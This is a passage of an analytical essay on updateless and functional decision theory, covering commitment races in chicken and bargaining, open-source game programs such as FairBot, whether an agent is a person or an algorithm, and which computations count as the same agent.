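The agent can act on some facts as soon as she learns them. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which Omega asks her for $1 if a bit is 0, and pays her $2 if it is 1 and she would have paid had it been 0. She may first look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit three times in four. She makes an average of 50 cents if she always pays, and 62.5 cents if she pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1. But the second figure assumes that Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it considers what she would have done. If Omega always sets that bit to 0 instead, she never receives the $2, and paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 loses her an average of 12.5 cents.

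The essay advises the deciding agent to learn everything that the predictor's calculation holds fixed, and only then to choose a policy. This specifies how much she may know, but the answer is different for each predictor, and she needs to know how the predictor works before she can apply the advice. Soto expects that some rules for choosing which facts to use will do well in the world as it is, and that no rule will do well for every prior.

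## What to do when several agents try to commit first

Omega and the predictor in Newcomb's problem have no stake in the agent's decision, so the agent only has to find the policy they reward. If the other party has goals of its own and can also choose a policy in advance, each side may gain by settling its choice before the other does.

### Why it can pay to be predicted

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) scores the outcomes from 4, for going straight while the other driver swerves, down to 1, for a crash. The table uses the same scores, except that a crash scores −7 because it is much worse than losing face. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

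| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 2 | −7, −7 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Alice can't avoid the choice by declining to play, because declining amounts to swerving.

Suppose Alice and Bob play chicken, and Bob predicts Alice perfectly and then does whatever is best for himself. If her policy is to go straight no matter what, he swerves, so she gets 4 and he gets 2. Bob does worse despite being the better predictor, because his best reply to "straight" is what Alice wants him to do. He would win every time at rock, paper, scissors, where each of her moves has a reply that beats it.

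*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the traditional example of a credible commitment, meaning one that others believe will be carried out. One driver detaches her steering wheel and throws it out of the car where the other driver can see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make such commitments "dual-use" because it can support both cooperation and extortion.

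In chicken, Alice gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel if Bob is wearing a blindfold. But if Bob can work out her policy by reasoning about her, she doesn't need to throw the wheel away, and he can avoid learning her policy only by refusing to think about her. Predicting another agent is an attempt to be later in logical time, but Demski points out that in chicken there is a sense in which one would rather be earlier.

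### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both drivers will want to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this is a general danger for agents who choose purely by expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. They give in because they consider only each option's future consequences, not how they came to face those options. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control whoever commits later.

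An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the others have committed to, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. It can avoid giving in to their commitments by making its own before it has thought much about them. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each of them gains by committing a little sooner. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

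Suppose Alice and Bob must each decide, before studying the other, whether to lock in a policy of going straight whatever they learn. The alternative is to wait, and to swerve if the other has locked in. Assume that if both wait, both swerve. If *p* is Alice's probability that Bob will wait, her options are worth:

- Lock in: 4*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 7
- Wait: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

She should lock in if *p* is above 0.9, and the same goes for Bob. Now give them different priors about who will yield.

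| | Probability that the other waits | Value of locking in | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 95% | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| Bob | 92% | 3.12 | 2.92 |

Both lock in, and they crash. Each made the better choice by their own prior, and neither was crazy, unlike the driver who never swerves in the example from Macé and colleagues. Discovering the truth before the crash wouldn't help them. An updateful Alice who saw that Bob had locked in would swerve and get 2, but an updateless Alice still values her policy at 3.45 and keeps going.

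Accurate beliefs make crashes rarer but don't eliminate them. Suppose everyone knows what share of drivers lock in. Locking in is better than swerving while that share is below 10 per cent and worse above it, so the share should settle at about 10 per cent. One meeting in a hundred then ends in a crash. Drivers average 2.9, whereas they would all get 3 if nobody could lock in and everyone swerved.

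The commitments can conflict even if both sides only want to defend themselves. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying heavily but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

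Standards of fairness can differ a lot. Suppose Carol and Dan have $100 to divide, and Dan has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Carol $66.67 and Dan $33.33, because each then gets two thirds of their maximum. If Carol has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Dan to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67. Each will see the other's demand as bullying, though both are only asking for what they think is fair.

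Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he isn't certain the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to that.

Parfit described a related contest in 1984. Two men share an island, and one always carries out his threats. He makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, which makes it pointless to threaten him. One day the master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both men die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to change himself this way but still irrational to refuse the coconut. Under UDT, refusing is right if the policy of ignoring threats was best according to the prior. But Parfit adds that the master had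 foolishly not threatened to ignore any such change in his slave. If he had done so in time, the slave could not have freed himself this way.

Perhaps agents could make their commitments conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work in which each player commits to an action that depends on the other's commitment. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then each commit to cooperating if the other does the same, which makes mutual cooperation stable. To do this, the players must reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

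The right conditions are harder to specify in chicken. If an agent says "I will go straight unless you have already committed", it gives its opponent a reason to commit first. When a reader proposed conditional commitments, Kokotajlo replied that finding the right exceptions takes a lot of thought. While thinking about them, an agent may realise that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and give in by making an exception for that opponent.

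### Every game as a repeated game

Demski claims that in logical time all games are iterated, or played repeatedly, even those that happen only once in ordinary time. An agent forecasts a game by looking at similar games that are small enough to work through. These include the same game between the same players when both have had less time to think. The results of these games are in the agent's logical past, and its own choice is in the logical past of versions of the players that think for longer.

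This would permit tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player with *n* steps of thought works out what the other would do with *n* − 1 steps and does the same. With no steps, it cooperates. Two players like this cooperate for any number of steps, including the number they have in the actual game.

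If a player defects at every level, a tit-for-tat opponent defects at every level except the lowest, so the player usually gets 1 instead of 3. The player could do better by cooperating at lower levels and defecting only at the level that counts. Tit-for-tat therefore works best when neither player can tell which level that is.

Repetition also permits much worse outcomes. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. For example, two players might cooperate in every tenth round, defect in the rest, and respond to any departure by defecting forever. Each averages 1.2 a round. A player who cooperates in any other round gets 0 in that round and 1 in every round afterwards. A player who defects in the tenth round gains 1 immediately and then loses an average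 of 0.2 a round forever. Neither player has a reason to change, although tit-for-tat would have given both 3 a round.

Thinking of the game as repeated makes cooperation possible without showing how rational players would arrive at it. Demski says that repeating the repeated game doesn't help, because the result is just a longer repeated game. He also thinks it is hard to separate learning how the other player behaves from teaching it how to behave. In chicken, a player might keep going straight to see whether the other learns to swerve. If both players do this, they crash every time. One of Demski's readers raised the further problem that two agents may not imagine the same series of smaller games.

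### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player has a program choose for it, and each program can read the other's source code. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* classifies games by how information flows between the choices, regardless of which choice is made first in clock time. With two players, A and B, there are four possibilities: neither choice can depend on the other, only B's can depend on A's, only A's can depend on B's, or each can depend on the other. Open-source games allow the last case, which is a loop.

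If two programs each tried to simulate the other before responding, they would simulate each other forever. The essay instead describes programs that search for proofs.

| Program | Rule | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperate if it can prove that the other cooperates, otherwise defect | Both cooperate |
| ContrarianBot | Defect if it can prove that the other cooperates, otherwise cooperate | Both cooperate |
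| RaifBot | Defect if it can prove that the other defects, otherwise cooperate | Both defect |

Two FairBots form a stable loop because if each proves that the other cooperates, both cooperate and the proofs are correct. ContrarianBot's loop with its copy is unstable, since if it proved that the copy cooperates, both would defect and the proof would be wrong. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, ContrarianBot finds no such proof and cooperates.

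RaifBot cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect, which makes it look more trusting than FairBot. But its search looks for mutual defection, which is also a stable loop. The essay concludes that a program can't form its beliefs first and consult its goals later when more than one belief would be self-fulfilling. The program's designer has to specify which loop to prefer, for example by giving it a list of acceptable outputs with the best first.

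This is a real advance for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because FairBot gets cooperation from its copy and never cooperates with a program that defects. Chicken is harder. If "cooperate" means swerving, ContrarianBot goes straight only when it can prove that the other program will swerve. Two ContrarianBots both swerve and get 3 each, but against a program that always goes straight, ContrarianBot swerves and gets 2. Anyone who expects to face ContrarianBot will therefore want to submit the program that always goes straight, and if both players do so, they crash. The programs can read each other, but the players have to choose their programs before reading anything, so they are back in a commitment race.

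### Bound by the most foolish past self

Early commitments can also hurt an agent when its own earlier selves made them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considers an agent that at time T respects every commitment it would have made at any time up to T. An exploiter can try T versions of the agent, and succeeds if any of them would have agreed to something foolish. If each of a hundred versions independently has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 63 per cent.

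Ngo suggests that the agent could gradually raise its threshold for making commitments. If each version were half as likely to agree as the one before, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however many versions there were. He also worries that an earlier self has to predict further ahead, so its mistakes compound. He would therefore also set a higher threshold for commitments whose benefits are meant to come much later.

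The drawback of a rising threshold is that the agent commits most easily when it is youngest and knows least, which is also when a commitment race would push it to commit.

One reply to Ngo is that UDT has no such stack of promises, because a single past self sets the whole policy. This is correct about UDT1.1 and answers the argument from numbers, but it doesn't answer the worry about foresight, because everything depends on that one early self. If that self has unlimited computing power and a good prior, the agent is safe. A realistic agent still has to choose how much that self may know, and in a commitment race it has a reason to choose too little.

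### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond stupidly to someone who appears committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the person demanding it gets slightly less than $5 on average. The same method works for larger demands.

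| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Average for the one demanding | Average for the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing to the demand earlier makes no difference, because the response depends on how much the other player demands, not when. A driver in chicken could follow the same kind of policy. If Alice goes straight against a committed Bob slightly more often than one time in eleven, he averages less than the 3 he could have got by waiting. This lowers her average against committed drivers from 2 to about 1.2, but it gives them a reason not to commit.

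An opponent may have already turned itself into something like a rock, which can't respond to incentives. A reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that refusing a rock's demand is still worthwhile because it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents often turned themselves into rocks to avoid negotiating, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse its demands, and the trick would stop working.

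The essay suggests a way to limit the damage when commitments overlap. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each, a small loss. But the loss grows quickly with the overlap. Under the same rule, two agents who each claimed 60 per cent would end up with 20 per cent each.

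The author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument for punishing rocks. An agent could make an exception for rocks that committed before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to them benefits the agent and, because they couldn't have known about the exception, doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock. But if every agent reasons this way, becoming a rock is advantageous after all, as long as it happens early and in ignorance of the exception. The argument survives only if the agent's refusal to yield can influence a simpler opponent that never modelled the agent in detail. The author thinks this may be possible if the refusal comes from reasoning simple enough for the opponent to imagine.

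Soto doubts that all capable agents would adopt Yudkowsky's policy. Someone who thinks $6 is his fair share can use the same tactic and punish people according to how far their idea of fairness is from his, so each side tries to shape the other's incentives. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents won't reward an opponent for being one level more sophisticated, and that he would refuse anyone who plays that way. Soto answers that this is another view about fairness, at a higher level, and that an agent's early beliefs may lead it to a different one. For instance, an agent that starts out convinced that most others are simulating it and will adapt to it has good reason to be stubborn.

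Soto is also unconvinced by the general argument that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to find a solution. Greater ability makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at finding ways to take a little more.

DiGiovanni is less pessimistic in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing. Agents who can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma may still fight, because that problem only requires them to settle on an outcome that both prefer to mutual defection. When they bargain, each may insist on a different outcome, even though both outcomes are better than a fight.

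Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and says he has made little progress. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a decision theory, even an informal one, and suspects the solution may just be for everyone to race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural issue he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and had no way of deriving one from first principles.

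## Whether the agent is a person or an algorithm

In discussions of UDT, "the agent" can mean a person, such as a woman at a cash machine who can get thirsty or lose $100, or it can mean S, the program that takes her input and returns her output. The distinction often doesn't matter, but it does when she asks how the choice she is about to make can be related to a forecast somebody made before she was born.

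A common answer is that the agent is wrong about what she is. Garrabrant contrasts the view "I am an algorithm" with the view "I am a physical object", and thinks most decision theorists have never really considered the first. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory is mainly an attempt to argue for the first view. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a forum post from around mid-2026, quotes him and criticizes the paper for never mentioning this commitment.

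### The argument and what it explains

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's decision is the output of S on her input.
2. S runs in more than one place, or someone elsewhere works out what it returns.
3. Nothing further makes one of those places the one where the deciding happens.

If all three are true, S makes the decision, and no body or machine that runs S has a better claim than any other to be the decider.

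The first premise is true by construction if the agent is a computer program. Applying it to a human being requires assuming that human choice is a kind of computation.

The second is easy to accept when Omega runs a full simulation of her. But many predictors only reason about her, so the premise needs accurate reasoning about S to count as a case of S. In the discussion of cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, one reader says that it does. If part of someone's mind works out what UDT would do given certain observations, then that part is itself an instance of UDT with those observations, even if the observations are false in that person's world. (How alike two computations must be to count as the same one is a separate problem.)

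Soares supports the third premise by appealing to symmetry. Suppose two physically identical people sit in identical rooms and are about to see and do the same things. He thinks that both are "you", and that once someone knows all the physical facts, there is no extra fact about which of them really is.

Suppose a predictor filled the opaque box in Newcomb's problem in 1996, and the agent chooses in 2026. If she is the body in front of the boxes, her choice seems to require an influence that travels back thirty years. If she is the algorithm S, it doesn't, because in 1996 the predictor worked out what S returns and filled the box because of the result, so the causation ran forward in time as usual. In 2026 S returns the same thing because it is the same algorithm with the same input.

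This account also limits what a choice can affect, which is an advantage over the vague claim that people influence the past. According to Soares, an agent who exists in several places can control what comes after each instance of her, but nothing before the earliest. Her choice can therefore affect the contents of a box filled in 1996, but not the weather in 1995.

### All one's copies at once

cousin_it puts the boldest version of the view in a slogan, "You're all your copies at once." He compares a thinking person to a sorting algorithm. When a program calls the algorithm to sort the list 1, 3, 2, the algorithm is "in" every universe that runs it on that list, and from the algorithm's point of view there is no fact about which of them it is in.

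His example is Sleeping Beauty. She wakes on Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. In cousin_it's reading of UDT, she can act as if there were no fact about what day it is.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to buy, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 40 cents twice on tails, so she makes 10 cents on average. She doesn't need to know the day, because her decision covers every waking at once. If she gave tails a probability of one half and counted only the ticket in her hand, she would expect to lose 10 cents and would refuse.

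The slogan claims more than the calculation supports. The calculation requires only that Beauty act *as if* there were no fact about which day it is, but there is one, and a nurse with a calendar could tell her.

The idea that an agent is all her copies until she learns which one she is doesn't go far enough for counterfactual mugging. Unlike Sleeping Beauty, the agent there has learned which way the coin fell, so on this view the heads side should no longer concern her. This confused a reader, and cousin_it replied that what matters on the heads side is whatever determines Omega's payment, not her counterpart there, who has seen something different. The payment might depend on a simulation of her seeing tails, or on any other computation that provably gives the same answer, and UDT doesn't distinguish between them. So what her choice governs on the heads side may not be a copy of her in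 any ordinary sense.

### The person around the algorithm

Soares agrees that exact duplicates are both "you", but he thinks people rarely need duplicates to explain how predictions work. Carlsmith had described a person whose perfect twin does whatever she does, even drawing a demon kitten eating a windmill if she draws one. Matching her drawing requires a copy of her entire mind, whereas cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires only a copy of the part that decides what to do there.

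To separate the person from the algorithm, Soares introduces Omicron, Omega's less capable little sister. She can't predict what someone will draw, but she can easily predict whether they will take one box. A drawing depends on a person's mood, memories and recent train of thought. For someone like Soares, taking one box depends on a short calculation that many other people would do in the same way. Omicron predicts his choice by reproducing that calculation and very little else about him.

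Soares thinks his decision procedure controls what comes after each place where it runs. He doesn't think that he, the whole person who contains that procedure, controls the past. He compares this to two people using calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, the other checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing it by 7. Soares regards himself as the second, longer calculation, and it would be odd to say that this calculation caused the first person's bet.

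Carlsmith identifies with his full self and expects influence at a distance to keep feeling magical to him. If his decision algorithm also ran in a squid-like person ten light years away, it would seem to him that "he" could control something very far off.

In reply, Soares imagines that he and Carlsmith are on opposite sides of a room, playing a stag hunt, where both players do best if they hunt a stag together but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing. Each recognizes the kind of game, does the same arithmetic and hunts the stag. Soares wouldn't say that either of them controls the other, because the arithmetic determines both choices. If they also each had to draw something to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would probably miss the bonus however hard they tried to pick an obvious subject.

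Carlsmith asks whether he at least controls the algorithm's output. Soares thinks the algorithm instead determines what the person does. He says he can't make his own decision theory take both boxes by trying, and that if he thought he could, he would have misidentified the part of himself that decides.

This removes most of the mystery from Newcomb's problem, but it also weakens the claim that the agent is an algorithm, because a person who contains or follows an algorithm is more than that algorithm.

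The difference matters in practice for anyone who hasn't settled on a decision theory. Soares grants that when a person is wavering between CDT and a theory like UDT, much more about her affects the choice, including her personality and the arguments she has just heard. Suppose Omicron knows what each theory recommends but can't tell which one she will settle on. Omicron's forecast is then the same whichever she settles on, so taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000. One reader pointed out that she then has no incentive to become someone who takes one box against this Omicron. Soares's argument works best for people who already follow his theory and for waverers whose deliberation the predictor has traced to its conclusion.

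### Does it follow that she is S?

The two calculators in Paris and Tokyo satisfy something very like the three premises. Each displays 7336 because that is the output of addition on 6288 and 1048. Addition runs in both places, and neither is its primary location. Yet nobody concludes that the Paris calculator *is* addition, since destroying the calculator would not affect addition.

The trouble is that "decider" can mean either whatever settles the answer, which for both calculators is addition, or whoever acts on the answer and lives with the result. The premises support the claim that S settles what the agent does, both in her own head and in Omega's. Concluding "I am S" requires the further assumption that a person is the same thing as whatever settles her choices.

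The third premise also holds in fewer cases than it seems to. One forum user objected that an exact copy of him in an identical room would still be a second person, because only one of the two would be made of the same matter as he was a moment earlier. That difference is a further, physical fact, but neither could tell from the inside which history was his, so neither could use it in deciding. The premise still holds for duplicates if it covers only facts the decider could use.

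The argument that an agent can't tell herself apart from the predictor fails for most predictors. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes has hands and is looking at two boxes, so she can easily tell that she isn't the predictor, which may by now be a page in a dead man's notebook. A defender can answer that S, the algorithm she runs, can't tell, because she reduces the problem to a few numbers before working out what to do, leaving out details such as her hands. This may well be true of S. But if she can tell where she is and S can't, she and S are not the same thing.

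In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds a related change of subject in FDT. An FDT agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended A or B, rather than what would happen if she chose A or B. Her question therefore concerns every agent who follows the theory. That is natural if the agent is an algorithm, but a person with one pair of boxes in front of her may reasonably want to ask what would follow from her own choice.

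UDT does not need the identity claim. The agent can say that she is a body whose choices come from S, and that the forecast depends on what S returns, so she wants S to return "one box". Dai's formula requires no more than this. *Towards a New Decision Theory* begins by asking the reader to put herself *in the place of* an AI's decision algorithm, which would be an odd request if she already were one.

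She gives up a quick answer to the causal decision theorist, who holds the forecast fixed because *her* act can't change it. She can no longer end the argument by replying, "But you are S, and S was there in 1996." She has to defend the claim originally in dispute, that the forecast should vary with her choice.

### What an algorithm can do, want and lose

Someone who says "I am S" wants S to be a single thing that is present in both the agent's head and Omega's, and that also acts. If S is a mathematical object, it pairs inputs with outputs in the way that addition pairs numbers with sums, and it cannot act. If S is a process running in a brain or a computer, it can act, but then the process in the agent's head and the one in Omega's are two different things, perhaps thirty years apart.

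One defence of the view that algorithms can choose starts from an uploaded person. If engineers copied someone's mind onto computers, she would still weigh options and choose between them, even though her program fixed the result in advance. This is a good reason to think that choosing doesn't require neurons. But the uploaded mind is a running program, so the example gives no reason to think that an unexecuted function chooses anything.

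A better option is to let "the agent" refer to all the processes that run S, taken together, just as a firm with branches in Paris and Tokyo is one firm that can sign contracts and lose money in both cities. This is close to what Soares says about exact duplicates, and it doesn't require abstract objects to own money. But a firm can't do business through a branch it never opened, and in counterfactual mugging the world in which the coin landed heads looks very much like such a branch.

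It is also difficult to say that S wants things as a person does. In Dai's setup, S acts on preferences that a programmer has translated from somebody else's, so it wants things in roughly the sense that a thermostat wants the temperature someone has set.

Treating a person as an algorithm may leave out some of what they want. Most people care especially about what happens to them. Decision theorists call such preferences indexical because they depend on words like "I", "here" and "now". Dai's utility function assigns a number to a whole set of execution histories, without singling out the one the agent is in. He has since pointed out that UDT assumes the agent has no indexical values, although humans seem to have them.

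Even an agent who accepted that she is the algorithm S could still ask which instance's money she should care about. Suppose two copies in identical rooms each get a button. If both press, the copy in the left-hand room gains $300 and the copy in the right-hand room loses $100. If S cares about both copies equally, it presses, since together they gain $200. If each copy cares only about herself and thinks she is equally likely to be in either room, she also presses, because she expects to gain $100. But once each copy learns which room she is in, the right-hand copy has a reason to refuse if she cares only about herself, but not if she cares equally about both.

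### Survival is a different question

The idea that a person is a pattern rather than a lump of matter is familiar from the philosophy of personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a machine that scans his body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers his childhood and continues his plans. Parfit argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person with her later self.

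This sounds like support for "I am an algorithm", but the two ideas sort cases differently.

| | Continues her mental life | Gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| An exact replica of her, with the same input | Yes | Yes |
| A predictor's accurate notes on whether she takes one box | No | Yes |
| A stranger who does the same arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Herself in forty years, converted to CDT | Yes | No |

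In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's notes record how the agent will choose but none of her memories. Nobody facing death would take comfort from such notes, but that one fact about her is enough for UDT. She is paying for the pension of the person she will be in forty years, yet in Newcomb's problem that future self might as well be someone else.

Parfit's account identifies which future lives a person has reason to care about in the way she cares about her own, while premises about the algorithm S describe what else will happen depending on what she chooses. An agent could use both, but she would need something like Parfit's account before she could apply the premises about S to her own interests. In MacAskill's bomb case, for instance, the updateless calculation includes her burning to death as a very large loss. If she were simply S, it would be hard to see why, since S will return the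 same output whether or not this particular body burns.

*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a proposal in the foundations of physics, starts from another question, namely what an agent should expect to observe next. It includes Parfit's machine among the puzzles that are hard to answer by describing the world from outside. UDT doesn't answer this question either. As cousin_it describes it, the theory has no notion of truth or probability apart from decision-making. Once someone has said how much she values each outcome, she can use UDT to decide whether to step into the machine, but not to predict whether she will wake up on Mars.

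Some people also doubt that anyone could copy a person. The lecture notes *Never forget where you came from* quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who agrees that minds exist in patterns of activity but thinks the patterns are much less "portable" than people suppose, because they depend on a particular physical and biological basis. If he is right, exact duplicates, perfect uploads and a predictor that knows what someone will draw may all be impossible. This would hardly affect Omicron, because a friend who has heard somebody talk about Newcomb's problem for ten minutes can often tell which boxes she would take without reproducing her biology.

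### Whether UDT needs a theory of what exists

Being an algorithm isn't enough to make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging; she has to give weight to a world she knows she isn't in. If the coin landed tails and only one world exists, every instance of S is in the tails world, where paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Likewise, the updateful functional agents described by MacDermott and colleagues take their copies into account but still take both boxes once they can see the million dollars.

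Dai offered two grounds for this in 2009. The first is Tegmark's hypothesis that all mathematical structures exist physically, which would make the heads world as real as this one. The second is that people may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, and he wrote that the structures then needn't exist "physically". In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he adds that refusing to update fits very well with the belief that all possible worlds exist. Updating means giving zero weight to every world one doesn't observe, and there is less reason to do that if those worlds exist.

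The first ground requires a large assumption for a decision about $100. The second requires a smaller one but persuades fewer people. If an agent says she doesn't care what happens in worlds that never came about, Dai's formula can't be used to show that she is mistaken.

Neither reason helps much if Omega uses a digit of pi. Dai thinks it makes no sense to say that *impossible* worlds exist too, and he is unsure what metaphysics would suit an agent that, unlike his own UDT1.1, doesn't update on logical facts.

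The dispute of 2026 began with an attack on FDT, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* objects that people on both sides then argued about the meaning of "rational" and about everyday commitments, but almost never about what exists. In its test case, somebody switches on an AI, and Omega immediately threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the AI pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only those it expects to pay. The AI has had no time to commit itself to anything, but FDT recommends that it refuse.

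Refusing is often the better policy. Suppose publication is as bad as losing *D* dollars. If Omega's forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that pays loses $99 on average and an agent that refuses loses 0.01*D*, so refusing is better if *D* is below $9,900. If the forecasts are right only 60 per cent of the time, a case the post also mentions, an agent that pays loses $60 on average and an agent that refuses loses 0.4*D*, so refusing is better only if *D* is below $150. In either case, an AI that has already received the threat and considers only future consequences will pay whenever *D* is above $100.

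The post offers three ways to make sense of refusing at that point. There may be other branches of reality in which refusing keeps the AI from being blackmailed. Refusing may make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or the AI may be the abstract computation that determines whether Omega makes the threat. All three are claims about what exists or what a choice can change. The post's author thinks something like them is true and wants defenders of FDT to say so openly.

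The third reading is hard to reconcile with Descartes's cogito. Someone who receives a threat seems to know at least that her experience is happening. To get FDT's answer by supposing that she might be only a computation in Omega's head, she would have to treat that experience as no evidence about whether a body is having it. The post's author finds this unbelievable. *Big Bots Don't Cry* (2025), an essay about computation and the mind, argues more generally that computation and even its execution are mathematical concepts, so one can't infer from a computational object that it exists, whereas Descartes could infer that he existed.

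One commenter answered that the agent can be completely certain she is having experiences, but under FDT she should not use that certainty when choosing a policy. This answers the objection but gives up the suggestion that she might be the computation in Omega's head. She is now a person who knows where she is, and she still needs a reason not to act on that knowledge.

Other commenters denied that FDT needs any metaphysics. They argued that a person can use probabilities without believing in branching universes, and that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also considers acts it will never perform. The post's author replied that a CDT agent imagines only what it could still make true, while an FDT agent imagines making its own present situation impossible. He is right about the difference, but a person can rank policies by how they do across imagined cases without thinking the cases are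 real, just as people judge a fire drill by how it would work in fires that never happen. However, the ranking alone doesn't give her a reason to follow the best policy when she already knows which case she is in.

Another commenter compared the case to poker. A player's best strategy may be to fold with a certain probability, so she rolls a die and folds if it comes up "fold", even in a single game against an alien who will leave at the speed of light. Nobody accuses her of believing in other worlds. The comparison relies on the commenter's assumption that folding loses her something on average, but in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, a player mixes only between moves that are equally good for her given what she knows. She therefore expects to lose nothing by following the die, whereas the newly created AI knows that by refusing it will lose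 *D* to save $100.

The same author had tried to avoid metaphysics in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, where an agent pays Omega out of loyalty to her past self. In a footnote, he says he thinks the attempt fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics. The newly created AI is a particularly hard case for this approach because it has no past self to be loyal to.

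## Judging which computations count as the same agent

Anyone who says that an agent is an algorithm, or only that an algorithm determines what the agent does, has to say which other computations count as that algorithm. Dai's formula is used to work out what would follow if the algorithm, S, returned one output instead of another. Every computation that counts as S then returns the new output too, while anything that doesn't depend on S stays the same.

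In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's choice depends on whether it counts the opponent's program as the same agent. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the program counts as the same agent, both players make the same move, so cooperating gets 3 and defecting gets 1. If it doesn't, the agent treats the opponent's move as fixed, and defecting gets 1 more than cooperating whichever move that is.

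### Four tests on three programs

Suppose three small programs read the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and return a move.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Doubler | Doubles the payoff for mutual defection, and cooperates if mutual cooperation pays at least that much |
| Halver | Halves the payoff for mutual cooperation, and cooperates if the result is at least the payoff for mutual defection |
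| Subtractor | Subtracts the payoff for mutual defection from the payoff for mutual cooperation, and cooperates if the difference is at least 2 |

With payoffs of 3 and 1, all three cooperate. Alice follows Doubler. To check whether its output is right, she compares what would happen if Doubler cooperated with what would happen if it defected. Her answer depends on how she tests whether two computations are the same.

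| Test | Against Doubler | Against Halver | Against Subtractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical source code | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Equal outputs on every input | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Equal outputs on the problem at hand | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Similarity of outputs by degree | Cooperate | Cooperate | Depends on the sample |

Requiring identical source code is too strict. Under that requirement, Doubler should defect against Halver, even though they make the same move in every possible game. Doubler should even defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs.

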